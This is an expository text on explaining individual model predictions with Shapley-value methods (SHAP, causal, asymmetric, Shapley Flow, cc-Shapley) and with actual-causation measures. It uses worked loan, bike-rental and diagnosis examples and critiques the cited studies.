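The causal explanation formula describes groups, but an applicant whom a bank has refused usually asks about one prediction. A common reply is a list of feature scores, often computed with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Researchers who use this rule disagree about whether to explain a prediction by the model's inputs alone or also by the causes of those inputs. The two approaches can give different scores for the same prediction, because only the second counts indirect effects.

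### The Shapley value and SHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a team earns together. Let the members join one by one, and credit each with the amount by which the team's earnings rise when he or she joins. This amount depends on who is already there, so the rule averages it over every possible order of joining. If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ earns without the others, member $i$ of a team $N$ of $n$ people receives

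$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. With two members there are two orders, so each member's credit is the average of two amounts.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets these four conditions. The credits add up to the team's whole earnings (efficiency). A member who never changes the earnings receives nothing. Two members who always add the same amount receive the same credit (symmetry). If the team plays two games, each member's credit for the combined game is the sum of their credits for the two games (linearity).

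SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies the rule to predictions. The members are the model's input features, and the amount to divide is the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. The number of possible groups doubles with each added feature, so a common version of SHAP uses a sample of the groups.

The rule requires a value $v(S)$ for every group of features $S$. This value is the model's output when the analyst knows only the features in $S$. The model needs all its inputs to run, so the analyst has to fill in any missing ones with many possible values and average the results, but researchers disagree about which values to use.

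*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with bicycle rentals. A model receives the season and the temperature and predicts how many bikes people will rent, but it uses only the temperature. In reality, season affects temperature. As an invented numerical example, suppose each quantity is measured as the difference from its average, the prediction equals the temperature, and each unit of season raises the expected temperature by 0.5. On a day with season 2 and temperature 3, the prediction is 3 above average.

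| What the analyst knows | Average prediction, temperatures from all days | Average prediction, temperatures from days in this season |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Season is 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature is 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The only entry that differs is what season adds when it comes first. If the analyst fills in temperatures from all days, season adds nothing in either order, so it scores 0 and temperature scores 3. If the analyst lets season shift the temperature, season adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its score averages 0.5. Temperature adds 3 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its score averages 2.5. An analyst who also requires causes to come before their effects uses only the order with season first, in which season scores 1 and temperature scores 2.

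### The model as the only mechanism

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the scores 0 and 3. What needs explaining, in their view, is an algorithm. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. Usually the two agree, but an engineer can type in a different season and leave the temperature field alone, and typing "July" does not warm the air. After such an intervention, the inputs that the engineer has not set keep the distribution they have in the data:

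$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $Y$ is its output, and $X_{\bar S}$ is the set of inputs outside $S$. Computing these scores requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. It doesn't require a causal graph of the world, so mistakes in such a graph can't affect the scores. For example, the scores are the same whether neighbourhood comes before or after race, although that order changed the direct effect in the mortgage study.

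Lundberg and Lee's theory fills in each missing feature with values typical of the features already known. As an approximation, their software used a simpler average, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the theory wrong. In their example, a model's output equals its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second input is always a copy of the first, and the model ignores it. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The theory's method gives each input a score of 0.25, because knowing the copy reveals the original. The second score would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the program responds to. Setting the inputs independently gives scores of 0.5 and 0.

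They also tested both methods on linear models, where they took the correct score of an input to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. They first simulated data with 3 and with 10 features, giving some features a coefficient of zero. They then used 10,299 smartphone motion recordings and, in each of 1,000 runs, trained a model to predict one randomly chosen feature from three others. Setting inputs independently produced the smaller errors, as it had to, because for a linear model that method yields exactly the score they had defined as correct. The experiments show that the other method's scores can differ greatly from the model's direct use of its inputs, but they can't show that an explanation should report direct use.

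An input at its average value scores zero by this measure, however heavily the model relies on it. Janzing and colleagues accept this because the scores explain why one output differs from the average output, and an average input contributes nothing to that difference.

A more serious objection is that treating inputs as independent can produce impossible people. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which the method may combine "never married" with "husband". Nobody like this appears in the training data, and the model's output for such a person may be arbitrary. The score still describes the program correctly, but it partly describes behaviour that no real applicant will encounter.

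The method yields only direct effects because the program's graph has an arrow from each input to the output but none between inputs, so there are no mediators. The software literature often calls the results "interventional" Shapley values. The interventions change the model's inputs, not the real-world conditions they describe, and a reader who misses this may take a score of 0 for season to mean that season does not affect rentals.

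### Letting the causes act

Heskes and colleagues want the scores to reflect the causes behind the model's inputs. They draw on norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. A model that uses only temperature makes the same prediction for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter, and the model-only scores are also the same. But 13 degrees may be cool for the autumn day and warm for the winter day, so people would explain the two predictions differently.

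Their causal Shapley values therefore use

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

where the intervention is on the real features, so that setting the season changes the temperatures that follow. This also differs from filling in typical values. Suppose a model predicts hotel bookings from season alone but receives the temperature as well. Warm days are typical of summer, so the method of typical values gives temperature half the credit for what it reveals about season. Causal Shapley values give it none, because heating the air would not change the season. In the same way they give no credit to a feature that only shares a hidden common cause with the one the model uses.

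The total contribution of feature $i$, when it joins after the features in $S$, splits into two parts. With $R$ for the remaining features, these are:

$$\text{direct} = E[f(x_i, X_R, x_S) \mid do(x_S)] - E[f(X_i, X_R, x_S) \mid do(x_S)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[f(x_i, X_R, x_S) \mid do(x_S, x_i)] - E[f(x_i, X_R, x_S) \mid do(x_S)]$$

For the direct part, the analyst puts the feature's actual value into the model and leaves the distribution of the remaining features unchanged. For the indirect part, the analyst keeps the feature at that value and lets the remaining features respond. Pearl's natural indirect effect instead keeps the factor at its reference value. Using the new value ensures that the two parts always add up to the total. The analyst then averages each part over the orders. For the bicycles, season has a direct part of 0 and an indirect part of 0.5, while all of temperature's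 2.5 is direct.

In the loan example both parts appear. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that the model's output is the approval probability, which averages 0.54. For Anna, with her low income, it is 0.20. The methods divide the difference of -0.34 as follows:

| | Group, direct | Group, indirect | Group, total | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs set independently | -0.04 | 0 | -0.04 | -0.30 |
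| Causal Shapley values | -0.04 | -0.03 | -0.07 | -0.27 |
| Group always first | -0.08 | -0.06 | -0.14 | -0.20 |

In the lower rows, income's contribution falls by as much as group's rises. All three rows average over other people's incomes, so a reader could not tell from them that the direct route played no part in Anna's own refusal.

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained a model made of many decision trees on seven features and specified that the long-term trend came first in the causal order, then the season, then the weather. For an October day and a December day, both at about 13 degrees, the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Under the model-only scores, temperature got almost all the credit, and the scores were nearly the same for the two days. Under the causal scores, season and temperature both got credit,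 and the scores differed between the days. The example illustrates the argument about what is normal, but it doesn't test whether people prefer or understand the causal scores, which Heskes and colleagues left to later user studies.

### Putting causes first

The scores of 1 for season and 2 for temperature come from asymmetric Shapley values, a method that Frye and colleagues had proposed shortly before. The method drops the symmetry condition, so the analyst can choose how much weight each order of the features receives instead of averaging over all orders equally. If one feature wholly determines another, symmetry forces the two to share the credit, but Frye and colleagues think an analyst may want to give all of it to the cause.

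Putting known causes first gives more credit to root causes. Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before the other inputs to a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, since it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses. Sex accounted for roughly 3% of the network's accuracy, which is substantial because always guessing the more common income class would already be right for 76% of the people.

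Putting effects first turns the method into a check for discrimination. In simulated university admissions that resemble the Berkeley case, women get in less often than men only because of their choice of department. Frye and colleagues put department before gender, so that gender's score measures what it adds once the department is known. The score vanished. In another simulation, men also recommended other men through referrals that the data did not record, and there the score was not zero. Ordinary Shapley values are generally nonzero in both cases and cannot tell them apart. (The admission formula printed in the appendix would favour women, so a sign must be wrong, but this does not affect the comparison.)

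Frye and colleagues' best check used one-second brain recordings, each cut into 178 time steps, from which a network detects epileptic seizures. With the steps in time order, the scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, so later steps added little. They then trained a separate network on each initial stretch of the recording, and the accuracies closely followed the running sum of the scores. The accuracies could have differed from that sum, so the match supports the scores as measures of how much information each step adds, but not as measures of a causal effect.

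Dropping symmetry allows a causal link of zero strength to change the scores. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.5, and knowing either feature alone leaves it at 0.5. When the output is 1, each feature therefore scores 0.25. If an analyst then declares that the first feature comes before the second in the causal order, even though it has no effect on the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, although the model and the data are unchanged. The symmetric causal scores stay at 0.25 each.

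Heskes and colleagues conclude that asymmetric scores suit cases with a clear order in time, and that symmetric scores are safer when the graph may be wrong. A user unsure whether a weak link exists would do better with symmetric scores, because they change only gradually as the link grows stronger.

### Crediting arrows instead of features

A feature in the middle of a causal chain receives influence and passes it on, but it gets a single score for both. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, see this as the flaw in all the methods above. Asymmetric values can give no credit to a feature that the model uses directly, and causal Shapley values make it share its credit with its causes. An analyst could lower a feature's score just by adding one of its effects to the graph. Shapley Flow avoids this by assigning credit to the arrows in the graph.

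Its main concept is the explanation boundary, a cut through the graph that separates the root causes from the output. Everything on the output side counts as "the model". If the cut runs just before the software, the explanation covers the software alone, as Janzing and colleagues prefer. If it runs just after the root causes, the "model" also includes the processes that produce the inputs, and the credits equal the asymmetric Shapley values. Wang and colleagues thus treat the dispute as being about where to cut.

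For the bicycles, the temperature of 3 consists of 1 that season would lead one to expect and 2 from other causes, such as the weather of that day. Measured against an average day, the arrows receive these credits:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Season to temperature | 1 |
| Other causes to temperature | 2 |
| Temperature to prediction | 3 |
| Season to prediction | 0 |

If the cut is just before the model, it crosses the arrows from season and temperature to the prediction, and season scores 0 and temperature 3. If the cut is just after the root causes, season scores 1 and the other causes score 2. The symmetric causal scores, 0.5 for season and 2.5 for temperature, differ from both sets of scores because they average over two orders.

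Three of the method's conditions carry over from Shapley. The credits of the arrows that cross any boundary add up to the whole difference in output, an arrow that never changes the output gets no credit, and the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's credits. The new condition, boundary consistency, requires an arrow that crosses two boundaries to have the same credit in both. The credit flowing into a feature therefore equals the credit flowing out, as with the 1 + 2 = 3 for temperature. Wang and colleagues prove that only Shapley Flow meets all four conditions.

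To remove an arrow, the analyst computes the feature at its head from the old value of the feature at its tail. Removing arrows one at a time can make important arrows seem unimportant. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and both have changed from 0 to 1. Removing either arrow alone leaves the output at 1. Shapley Flow instead adds the arrows in every permitted order. The first arrow added raises the output from 0 to 1, and each arrow comes first in half the orders, so each receives a credit of 0.5. In larger graphs, the algorithm passes a new value along one route to the output, credits the change in output to every arrow on that route, and then takes the next route. It averages the credits over the permitted orders of the routes.

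Wang and colleagues first compared methods on linear models, in which they could calculate the true direct and indirect effects. They used random graphs with ten variables and an American nutrition survey of 9,932 people, which records 18 measurements and later survival. These were the average errors:

| Method | Direct, survey | Direct, random graphs | Indirect, survey | Indirect, random graphs |
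|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs set independently | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Typical values filled in | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is only a sanity check, as Wang and colleagues call it, because Shapley Flow was given the same graph that defined the true effects, and the other methods produce one number per feature while the table requires two. The comparison also omits causal Shapley values, which appeared at about the same time.

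The survey case is more informative because it shows how the methods mislead. The scores are for one person, and a positive score means that the input raises the predicted risk of death. Age scored 0.10 with inputs set independently and 0.16 with asymmetric values, but -0.26 with typical values filled in, as if being older protected this person. This happened because the person's magnesium level is typical of someone older, so learning the true age lowers the expected risk. Serum protein scored -0.09 with inputs set independently but zero with asymmetric values. The asymmetric method credited its effect to "blood protein", a label that the researchers had placed above it in the graph to group related measurements. The arrows show both effects, as well as how much of age's influence runs through blood pressure.

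However, Shapley Flow needs the complete causal graph. Wang and colleagues based their graph for the survey on what they call their limited understanding, and they describe it as an oversimplification for illustration. They argue that the other methods also make causal assumptions without stating them. Each of those methods does make an unstated assumption when it picks a boundary, but an analyst who sets inputs independently doesn't have to be right about how age affects blood pressure.

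### When the outcome causes the inputs

Season and temperature help cause bike rentals. In medical diagnosis the direction is often reversed, because a disease causes the test results that a model uses to predict it. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) argue that most causal versions of the Shapley value fail in such cases. In their example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a glucose test, against the doctor's instructions. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate.

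An accurate model will use both glucose and breakfast. At a glucose level of 130, the example's formula puts the probability of diabetes at about 99% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrates but about 1% after 80 units, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative score, and a careless reader could conclude that it protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe computed causal Shapley values for this example and again found negative scores for large breakfasts, which they call false.

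The negative score for breakfast is correct as a description of the software, because entering a larger breakfast at the same glucose level lowers the model's output. It is wrong only as a claim about what causes or prevents diabetes. The published score averages breakfast's contribution over two orderings of the inputs. If breakfast comes first, its negative direct effect on the prediction and its positive indirect effect through glucose cancel out, so its contribution is zero. If glucose comes first, only the negative direct effect is left. A user who saw the direct and indirect effects separately would be less likely to misread the score.

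Martin and Haufe propose a different remedy. To score a feature, they intervene on the features that have already joined but only observe the feature itself:

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Here $Y$ is the disease, not the model's output. Breakfast now scores zero and glucose gets all the credit. But the scores no longer add up to the prediction, and they describe how each feature relates to the disease rather than how a particular program uses it. They suit a scientist studying diabetes better than a patient who wants to know why a program flagged him.

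Martin and Haufe's comparison with other methods is still useful. Causal methods that credit a feature only for its effect on the disease give both glucose and breakfast zero, because neither causes diabetes. Asymmetric values, slightly modified, give breakfast the correct value. But if diabetes causes one symptom, which then causes another, they give the later symptom no credit, whereas in a chain of causes leading to the disease they do credit the more distant cause. Martin and Haufe tested their own method mainly on simulated data, plus one set of protein measurements with a known causal graph. Their method requires a full graph without hidden confounders, and the number of models to fit grows quickly with the number of features.

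### Where the causal order comes from

The package *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values in R and Python, so software is no longer an obstacle. The user supplies a partial causal order, in which features of equal rank form a group. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state whether the features in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another.

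The choice between a hidden common cause and mutual influence can decide the whole result. If a hidden cause links two features, setting one leaves the other unchanged, but if they influence each other, setting one changes the other. Heskes and colleagues prove that if a user puts all features into one group and assumes a hidden common cause, causal Shapley values become the model-only scores that Janzing and colleagues defend. If the user instead assumes mutual influence, they become the scores with typical values filled in, which Janzing and colleagues reject. A user who knows little about the domain may therefore choose between opposing methods by setting one software option.

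*A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* (Bucur, 2025), a talk by one of the inventors of causal Shapley values, lists several ways applied researchers have dealt with this. A study of social inequality and the spread of COVID-19 considered three plausible partial graphs, so that readers could see how much the scores depended on the choice of graph. Engineers studying a tunnel-boring machine used an algorithm to infer the graph from the data.

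When no expert is available, the graph can be inferred from data, but it is hard to tell whether the result is right. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, inferred one from the records of 891 Titanic passengers, with sex, ticket class and age as the main causes of survival. They supported this result by noting that SHAP ranks the same features highest, but they had criticised SHAP for capturing associations instead of causes, so its ranking can't confirm the direction of any arrow in the graph. They also ran no test on data with a known graph. Frye and colleagues advise users to have a domain expert verify any causal information before using it, because wrong information would cancel the benefit of the method.

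### What each view leaves out

Suppose the bank changes its software to ignore group and approve everyone at the rates it now applies to group 0. The average approval probability rises to 0.59, and Anna's stays at 0.20. With inputs set independently, group scores 0 and her low income scores -0.39. Anna correctly learns that the software would have treated anyone with her income the same way. But this method gives no credit to upstream causes, so it leaves out her group's effect on her income, as SHAP did with race in Rajamanickam's mortgage study.

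With group placed first, group scores -0.09 and income -0.30. The group score reflects the lower incomes of group 1, but the software never uses group as an input. An engineer who read -0.09 as a fault in the program would not find it in the code, and removing group from the application form would not change any decisions. A regulator might wrongly accuse the bank of marking applicants down for their group. Causal Shapley values give group a smaller score, -0.045, which could be misread in the same way. Reporting the direct and indirect parts separately would prevent the mistake, since the direct part is zero under all these methods.

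A chart of the scores would look much the same in each case, with one bar for group and one for income, so the bank would have to tell Anna what the bars measure. For any score other than the model-only one, it would also have to tell her which causal graph it assumed.

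## Finding which path was active in a single decision

None of the scores for Anna shows that her refusal came about entirely through her income. Researchers who study actual causation think an explanation of a single decision should show this. An actual cause is a factor that brought about the outcome in a particular case, rather than one that tends to bring it about. A path with a large average effect may have been inactive in a given decision, and a factor may have caused an outcome even though changing that factor alone would not have changed the outcome.

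### A bank that checks credit only for men

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank. The bank checks men's credit and lends to those who pass. It rejects all women without checking their credit. The bank refuses Alice, a woman with bad credit.

Most people would say that the bank refused Alice because she is a woman, since it never looked at her credit. The usual way to test such a claim is to change one factor and see whether the outcome changes. Here that test finds no cause at all:

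| Change | Failed check? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Refused |
| Alice is a man | Yes | Refused |
| Alice has good credit | No | Refused |
| Alice is a man with good credit | No | Granted |
| Alice is a man, and "no failed check" is held fixed | No | Granted |
| Alice has good credit, and "no failed check" is held fixed | No | Refused |

Alice would have been refused the loan even as a man, because she would have failed the credit check, and even with good credit, because the bank refuses every woman. Changing both factors would get her the loan, but this test would make her credit as responsible for the refusal as her sex. Holding a fact fixed separates the two factors. Alice did not in fact fail a credit check, and if that stays true while her sex changes, she gets the loan. If her credit changes instead, no fact can be held fixed that gets her the loan, because she is still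 a woman.

In mediation analysis, the failed check is a mediator, and the change from refused to granted is the natural direct effect of Alice's sex. If a granted loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, this direct effect is 1. The total effect is 0, because a man with bad credit fails the check and is still refused.

Urbaniak and colleagues point out that tracing the bank's actual steps leads to the same verdict, because credit can influence the decision only through a failed check, and Alice had none. So the verdict doesn't rest only on the case of a man with bad credit and no failed check, a combination the bank's rules never produce.

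### Halpern's definition

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern made this reasoning into a general definition, which revises one he had developed with Pearl. In the version of 2015, a set of factors $C$ with actual values $c^*$ is an actual cause of the outcome $y^*$ if it meets three conditions:

- The factors had the values $c^*$, and the outcome was $y^*$.
- There are other variables $T$ such that, if they stay at their actual values $t^*$ while $C$ changes to some other values $c'$, the outcome is no longer $y^*$.
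- No smaller part of $C$ meets the first two conditions.

$T$ may be empty. For example, the same bank refuses Bob, who has bad credit. He would have got the loan with good credit, so his credit is an actual cause of the refusal even with nothing held fixed.

By this definition, group membership was a cause of both Anna's and Ben's refusals in the earlier loan example. When income is held fixed, changing the group still gets Ben the loan but no longer gets Anna one, which shows which path was active in each decision.

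If two people fire fatal shots at the same moment, removing either shot alone would not prevent the death, and the definition counts the pair as the cause. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility for such cases, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the factor. The death depends on one shot only if the other is removed, so $k$ is 1 and each shot's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

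The definition gives only a yes or no, and one suitable choice of $T$ is enough for a yes. Urbaniak and colleagues imagine someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump, and someone else who drops one far away, where it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the petrol station. Under the definition, both people count equally as causes of the fire. The number of sets to search grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the definition assumes a deterministic model.

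### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl's probabilities of causation allow for chance. Let $c$ be the factor's actual value, $c'$ the alternative and $y$ the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probabilities of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), and of both together (PNS) are:

$$PN = P(Y_{c'} \neq y \mid C = c,\, Y = y)$$

$$PS = P(Y_{c} = y \mid C = c',\, Y \neq y)$$

$$PNS = P(Y_{c} = y,\; Y_{c'} \neq y)$$

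The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the factor would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. To apply either one to a particular person, the analyst also conditions on what else is known about that person. The 0.45 chance that Anna would have received the loan in group 0 is a probability of necessity conditioned in this way.

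Urbaniak and colleagues then make the bank's decisions partly random. The bank now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. Men who pass the check always get the loan, and men who fail get it 5% of the time. Women who pass get it 90% of the time, and women who fail never get it.

As a man, Alice would have had a 0.9 chance of a check and then a 0.05 chance of a loan despite failing it, so the probability of necessity for her sex is 0.045. With good credit, she would have had a 0.2 chance of a check and then a 0.9 chance of a loan, so the probability of necessity for her credit is 0.18. Both probabilities of sufficiency are 1, because a woman with bad credit never gets a loan, and the PNS values are also 0.045 and 0.18. By this measure her credit matters four times as much as her sex, although the bank probably never looked at her credit.

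The measure goes wrong because changing Alice's sex also changes whether she fails the check. Kawakami and Tian (2025), in *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation*, introduce versions that account for the path: a controlled direct, a natural direct and a natural indirect PNS. A natural direct version for Alice can be written in Pearl's notation, with $M$ for the failed check:

$$P(Y_{c} = y,\; Y_{c',M_{c}} \neq y)$$

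With probability 0.7, the bank would check Alice as a man but not as a woman. She then has no failed check as a woman, and with that held fixed, the man gets the loan. With probability 0.2, the bank would check her either way. The failed check then stays, and the chance of a loan is 0.05. This adds up to 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.71. For her credit the direct value is 0, because credit acts only through the failed check. Her sex now comes out well ahead, as it should. ("Direct" here covers every route that avoids the failed check, including the bank's choice of whom to check.)

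Kawakami and Tian prove theorems for estimating their versions from observational data and apply them to a psychology dataset. Such results require assumptions about the people studied, because all these probabilities are cross-world quantities. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, when Kawakami and Tian earlier studied the versions without mediators, they assumed monotonicity, which roughly means that the factor never pushes different people in opposite directions.

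### Averaging over what to hold fixed

In Alice's case it is easy to see which variable to hold fixed, but a model with dozens of mediators offers many candidates. Halpern's definition searches for one choice that works. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many choices, and call the result probabilistic causal impact. The computation repeats these steps:

1. Draw a set $C$ of suspected causes to change and a set $T$ of variables to hold fixed. For Alice, the suspects are her sex and her credit. Sex alone, credit alone and both together each have probability 1/3, and the failed check is held fixed in half the draws.
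2. Draw other values for the suspects in $C$. For yes-or-no factors there is only one. For a factor such as income, the analyst has to decide how far a value must be from the actual one to count as different.
3. Draw the unobserved factors, and run the model twice with them. In the sufficiency run, the suspects in $C$ keep their actual values, to see whether the outcome persists. In the necessity run, they take the other values, to see whether it changes. The variables in $T$ keep their actual values in both runs.
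4. Count 1 if the outcome persists in the sufficiency run and changes in the necessity run, and 0 otherwise.

A factor's score is the average count, where draws that leave the factor out count as 0. With $Y^s$ and $Y^n$ for the outcomes of the sufficiency and necessity runs and $p(C,T)$ for the probability of a draw, the score of a factor $X$ is

$$\sum_{(C,T):\,X\in C} p(C,T)\; P(Y^s = y,\; Y^n \neq y)$$

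For a continuous outcome, the count becomes $|Y^n - y| - |Y^s - y|$. It is high if the outcome moves far from $y$ when the suspects change and stays close to $y$ when they don't.

These are Alice's results, with SHAP for comparison. Causal Shapley values would equal the SHAP values here because neither sex nor credit affects the other.

| | Sex | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
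| Causal impact, nothing held fixed | 0.315 | 0.360 |
| Causal impact, failed check held fixed in half the draws | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| The same, but never changing both factors together | 0.189 | 0.045 |

Sex ranks first only in the versions that hold the failed check fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues print 0.263 and 0.199 instead of 0.394 and 0.298, and they print 0.210 and 0.240 for the version with nothing held fixed. Their worked calculation multiplies twice by the two-thirds chance that a draw includes the factor, but their definition and algorithm multiply by it only once. The ranking is the same whether the multiplication is done once or twice.

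The bottom row, which follows from the same model, shows how much the scores depend on the weights. The score for sex is about a third higher than the score for credit if the draws may change both factors, and four times as high if they may change only one. In the first case, most of the score for credit comes from draws that also change Alice's sex.

Suppose the bank's records confirm that nobody checked her credit. Her sex then scores 0.44, and her credit still scores 0.29, all of it from draws that change both factors. Urbaniak and colleagues want a blocked cause to keep a small share because the bank might have checked her credit, but here the records rule that out. If the draws change only one factor at a time, her credit correctly scores 0. Urbaniak and colleagues advise analysts to vary the size of the sets and see whether the ranking holds. Here it would hold even though the credit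 score would go from 0 to two-thirds of the score for sex.

### How well the score performs

In theory, the score agrees with Halpern's definition if every permitted draw has a nonzero probability, every alternative value is possible, and no suspect is fully determined by the others. With the unobserved factors held fixed, a set of suspects then contributes to the score exactly when it meets the first two of Halpern's conditions. The actual causes are the contributing sets that don't contain a smaller contributing set. This guarantee doesn't extend to the sizes of the averaged scores.

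Urbaniak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated outcome with several kinds of causes. Two causes add to the outcome, two compete so that only the larger counts, one works only while a gate is open, and a further variable has no effect. They report that the method passed all ten checks, such as scoring an active cause higher than a blocked one, but they had left out two other checks that failed. Both concerned the gated cause. Its score should have changed when the gate opened, and should then have matched the score of an ordinary cause of the same strength. Some of the ten checks also do not follow from Halpern's definition, which has no counterpart to the sufficiency run.

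Another test uses a chain in which a signal affects a mediator and the mediator affects the outcome. SHAP and causal Shapley values both give the signal and the mediator 0.25 each. These are the causal impact scores:

| | Signal | Mediator | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing held fixed | 0.249 | 0.283 | 0.034 |
| The other variable sometimes held fixed | 0.186 | 0.319 | 0.133 |

The small margin arises because restoring the signal leaves more noise in the outcome than restoring the mediator does. The larger margin comes mostly from the method itself. Holding the mediator fixed blocks the signal's only path, so the signal scores 0 in those draws. The mediator's score rises only because more of the draws include it. Urbaniak and colleagues call this comparison illustrative because the two scores hold different variables fixed. They describe ranking the nearer cause higher as a convention.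 The same convention would lower the score of Anna's group, which acted only through her income.

Averaging can give a positive score to a cause that played no part in the outcome, as a puzzle from the literature shows. One enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and another shoots his canteen empty. If the traveller dies of cyanide, Pearl's probability of actual causation is 1 for the poisoner and 0 for the shooter, while causal impact gives them 1/3 and 5/24. In a variant, the poison is usually too weak to kill and the traveller dies of thirst. Causal impact still gives the poisoner 1/8, although Urbaniak and colleagues grant that nothing he did could have killed this traveller.

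The poisoner's score in the cyanide death falls from 1/3 to 5/24 when the poison is unreliable, as they want. But by their own account, this is because the new model has one more variable that the draws may hold fixed, which changes the weights. An analyst who described the same events in more detail could therefore get a different score.

The method's main advantage is speed. On a family of stone-throwing problems, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at about 17 variables. A version of causal impact using only the necessity run reached somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour. It identified the right cause in at least 85% of cases up to 89 variables according to the paper's introduction, or up to about 60 according to its overview of results. These problems suit sampling because if holding a few variables fixed reveals a cause, holding more fixed reveals it too.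 If only one rare combination reveals the cause, a sample may miss it, and finding it can take as many tries as an exact search.

The method also ran on a house-valuation model in commercial use, with components trained on millions of data points. It spread responsibility across the model's internal variables, whereas SHAP concentrated it on a few near the output. Nobody knows the correct division of responsibility for this model, and the variable names are confidential, so the result shows only that the computation is feasible.

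The analyst always needs a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened. A bank with fixed rules like those in Alice's case can take the model from its own procedures. But to model the causes of an applicant's income, it has to fit equations to data, and different equations can fit the same data equally well. If the equations are wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and the user won't be able to tell from the scores.

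### Counting the people harmed along each path

Without such a model, it may still be possible to estimate how many people each path harms. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, count a person as harmed if a treatment makes his or her outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. With 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, they define three shares of the population:

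$$\text{direct: } P(Y_{1,M_0} < Y_0) \qquad \text{indirect: } P(Y_1 < Y_{1,M_0}) \qquad \text{total: } P(Y_1 < Y_0)$$

Unlike Pearl's natural indirect effect, the indirect share keeps the treatment at its new value. The direct and indirect shares need not add up to the total share. In one example, the direct path harms half the population and the indirect path offsets that harm, while the reverse happens for the other half. Nobody is worse off overall, so the total share is 0, but the direct and indirect shares are each one half. Average effects would also miss these harms, since the gains and losses along each path cancel out across the population.

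These shares are also cross-world quantities, so even a randomised trial can't determine them. Yan and colleagues calculate limits instead. Let $F_{1,M_0}(t)$ and $F_0(t)$ be the proportions of people whose outcomes $Y_{1,M_0}$ and $Y_0$ are at most $t$. The direct share is at least the largest value of $F_{1,M_0}(t) - F_0(t)$, or 0 if that is negative. They use the opposite difference, $F_0(t) - F_{1,M_0}(t)$, to calculate an upper limit. Calculating the limits separately for each group of people with the same background characteristics and then averaging them makes the range narrower.

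In the loan example, the software would refuse 32% of people if it treated them as group 0, and 48% if it treated them as group 1 with unchanged incomes. The direct path therefore harms at least 16% of them. In the equations used for Anna and Ben, it harms exactly 16%, but other equations with the same approval rates and independent unobserved factors could raise this to 36%.

The same reasoning applies to a single applicant's record. For a refused high earner from group 1, like Ben, the chance that the software would have approved him in group 0 at the same income is between 50% and 100%. For a refused low earner, like Anna, that chance is between 0% and 25%, so we can't rule out from the bank's records alone that the direct path was the reason she was refused.

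## Decisions made in several steps by people and AI agents

In the loan examples, the software made a single decision, and the mediators were facts about the applicant. When people and AI agents act in turn, the mediators include their later choices. A doctor who changes a patient's treatment also changes the patient's condition the next day, which affects what an AI assistant recommends and whether the doctor agrees. An early step can affect the outcome entirely through its effect on later steps.

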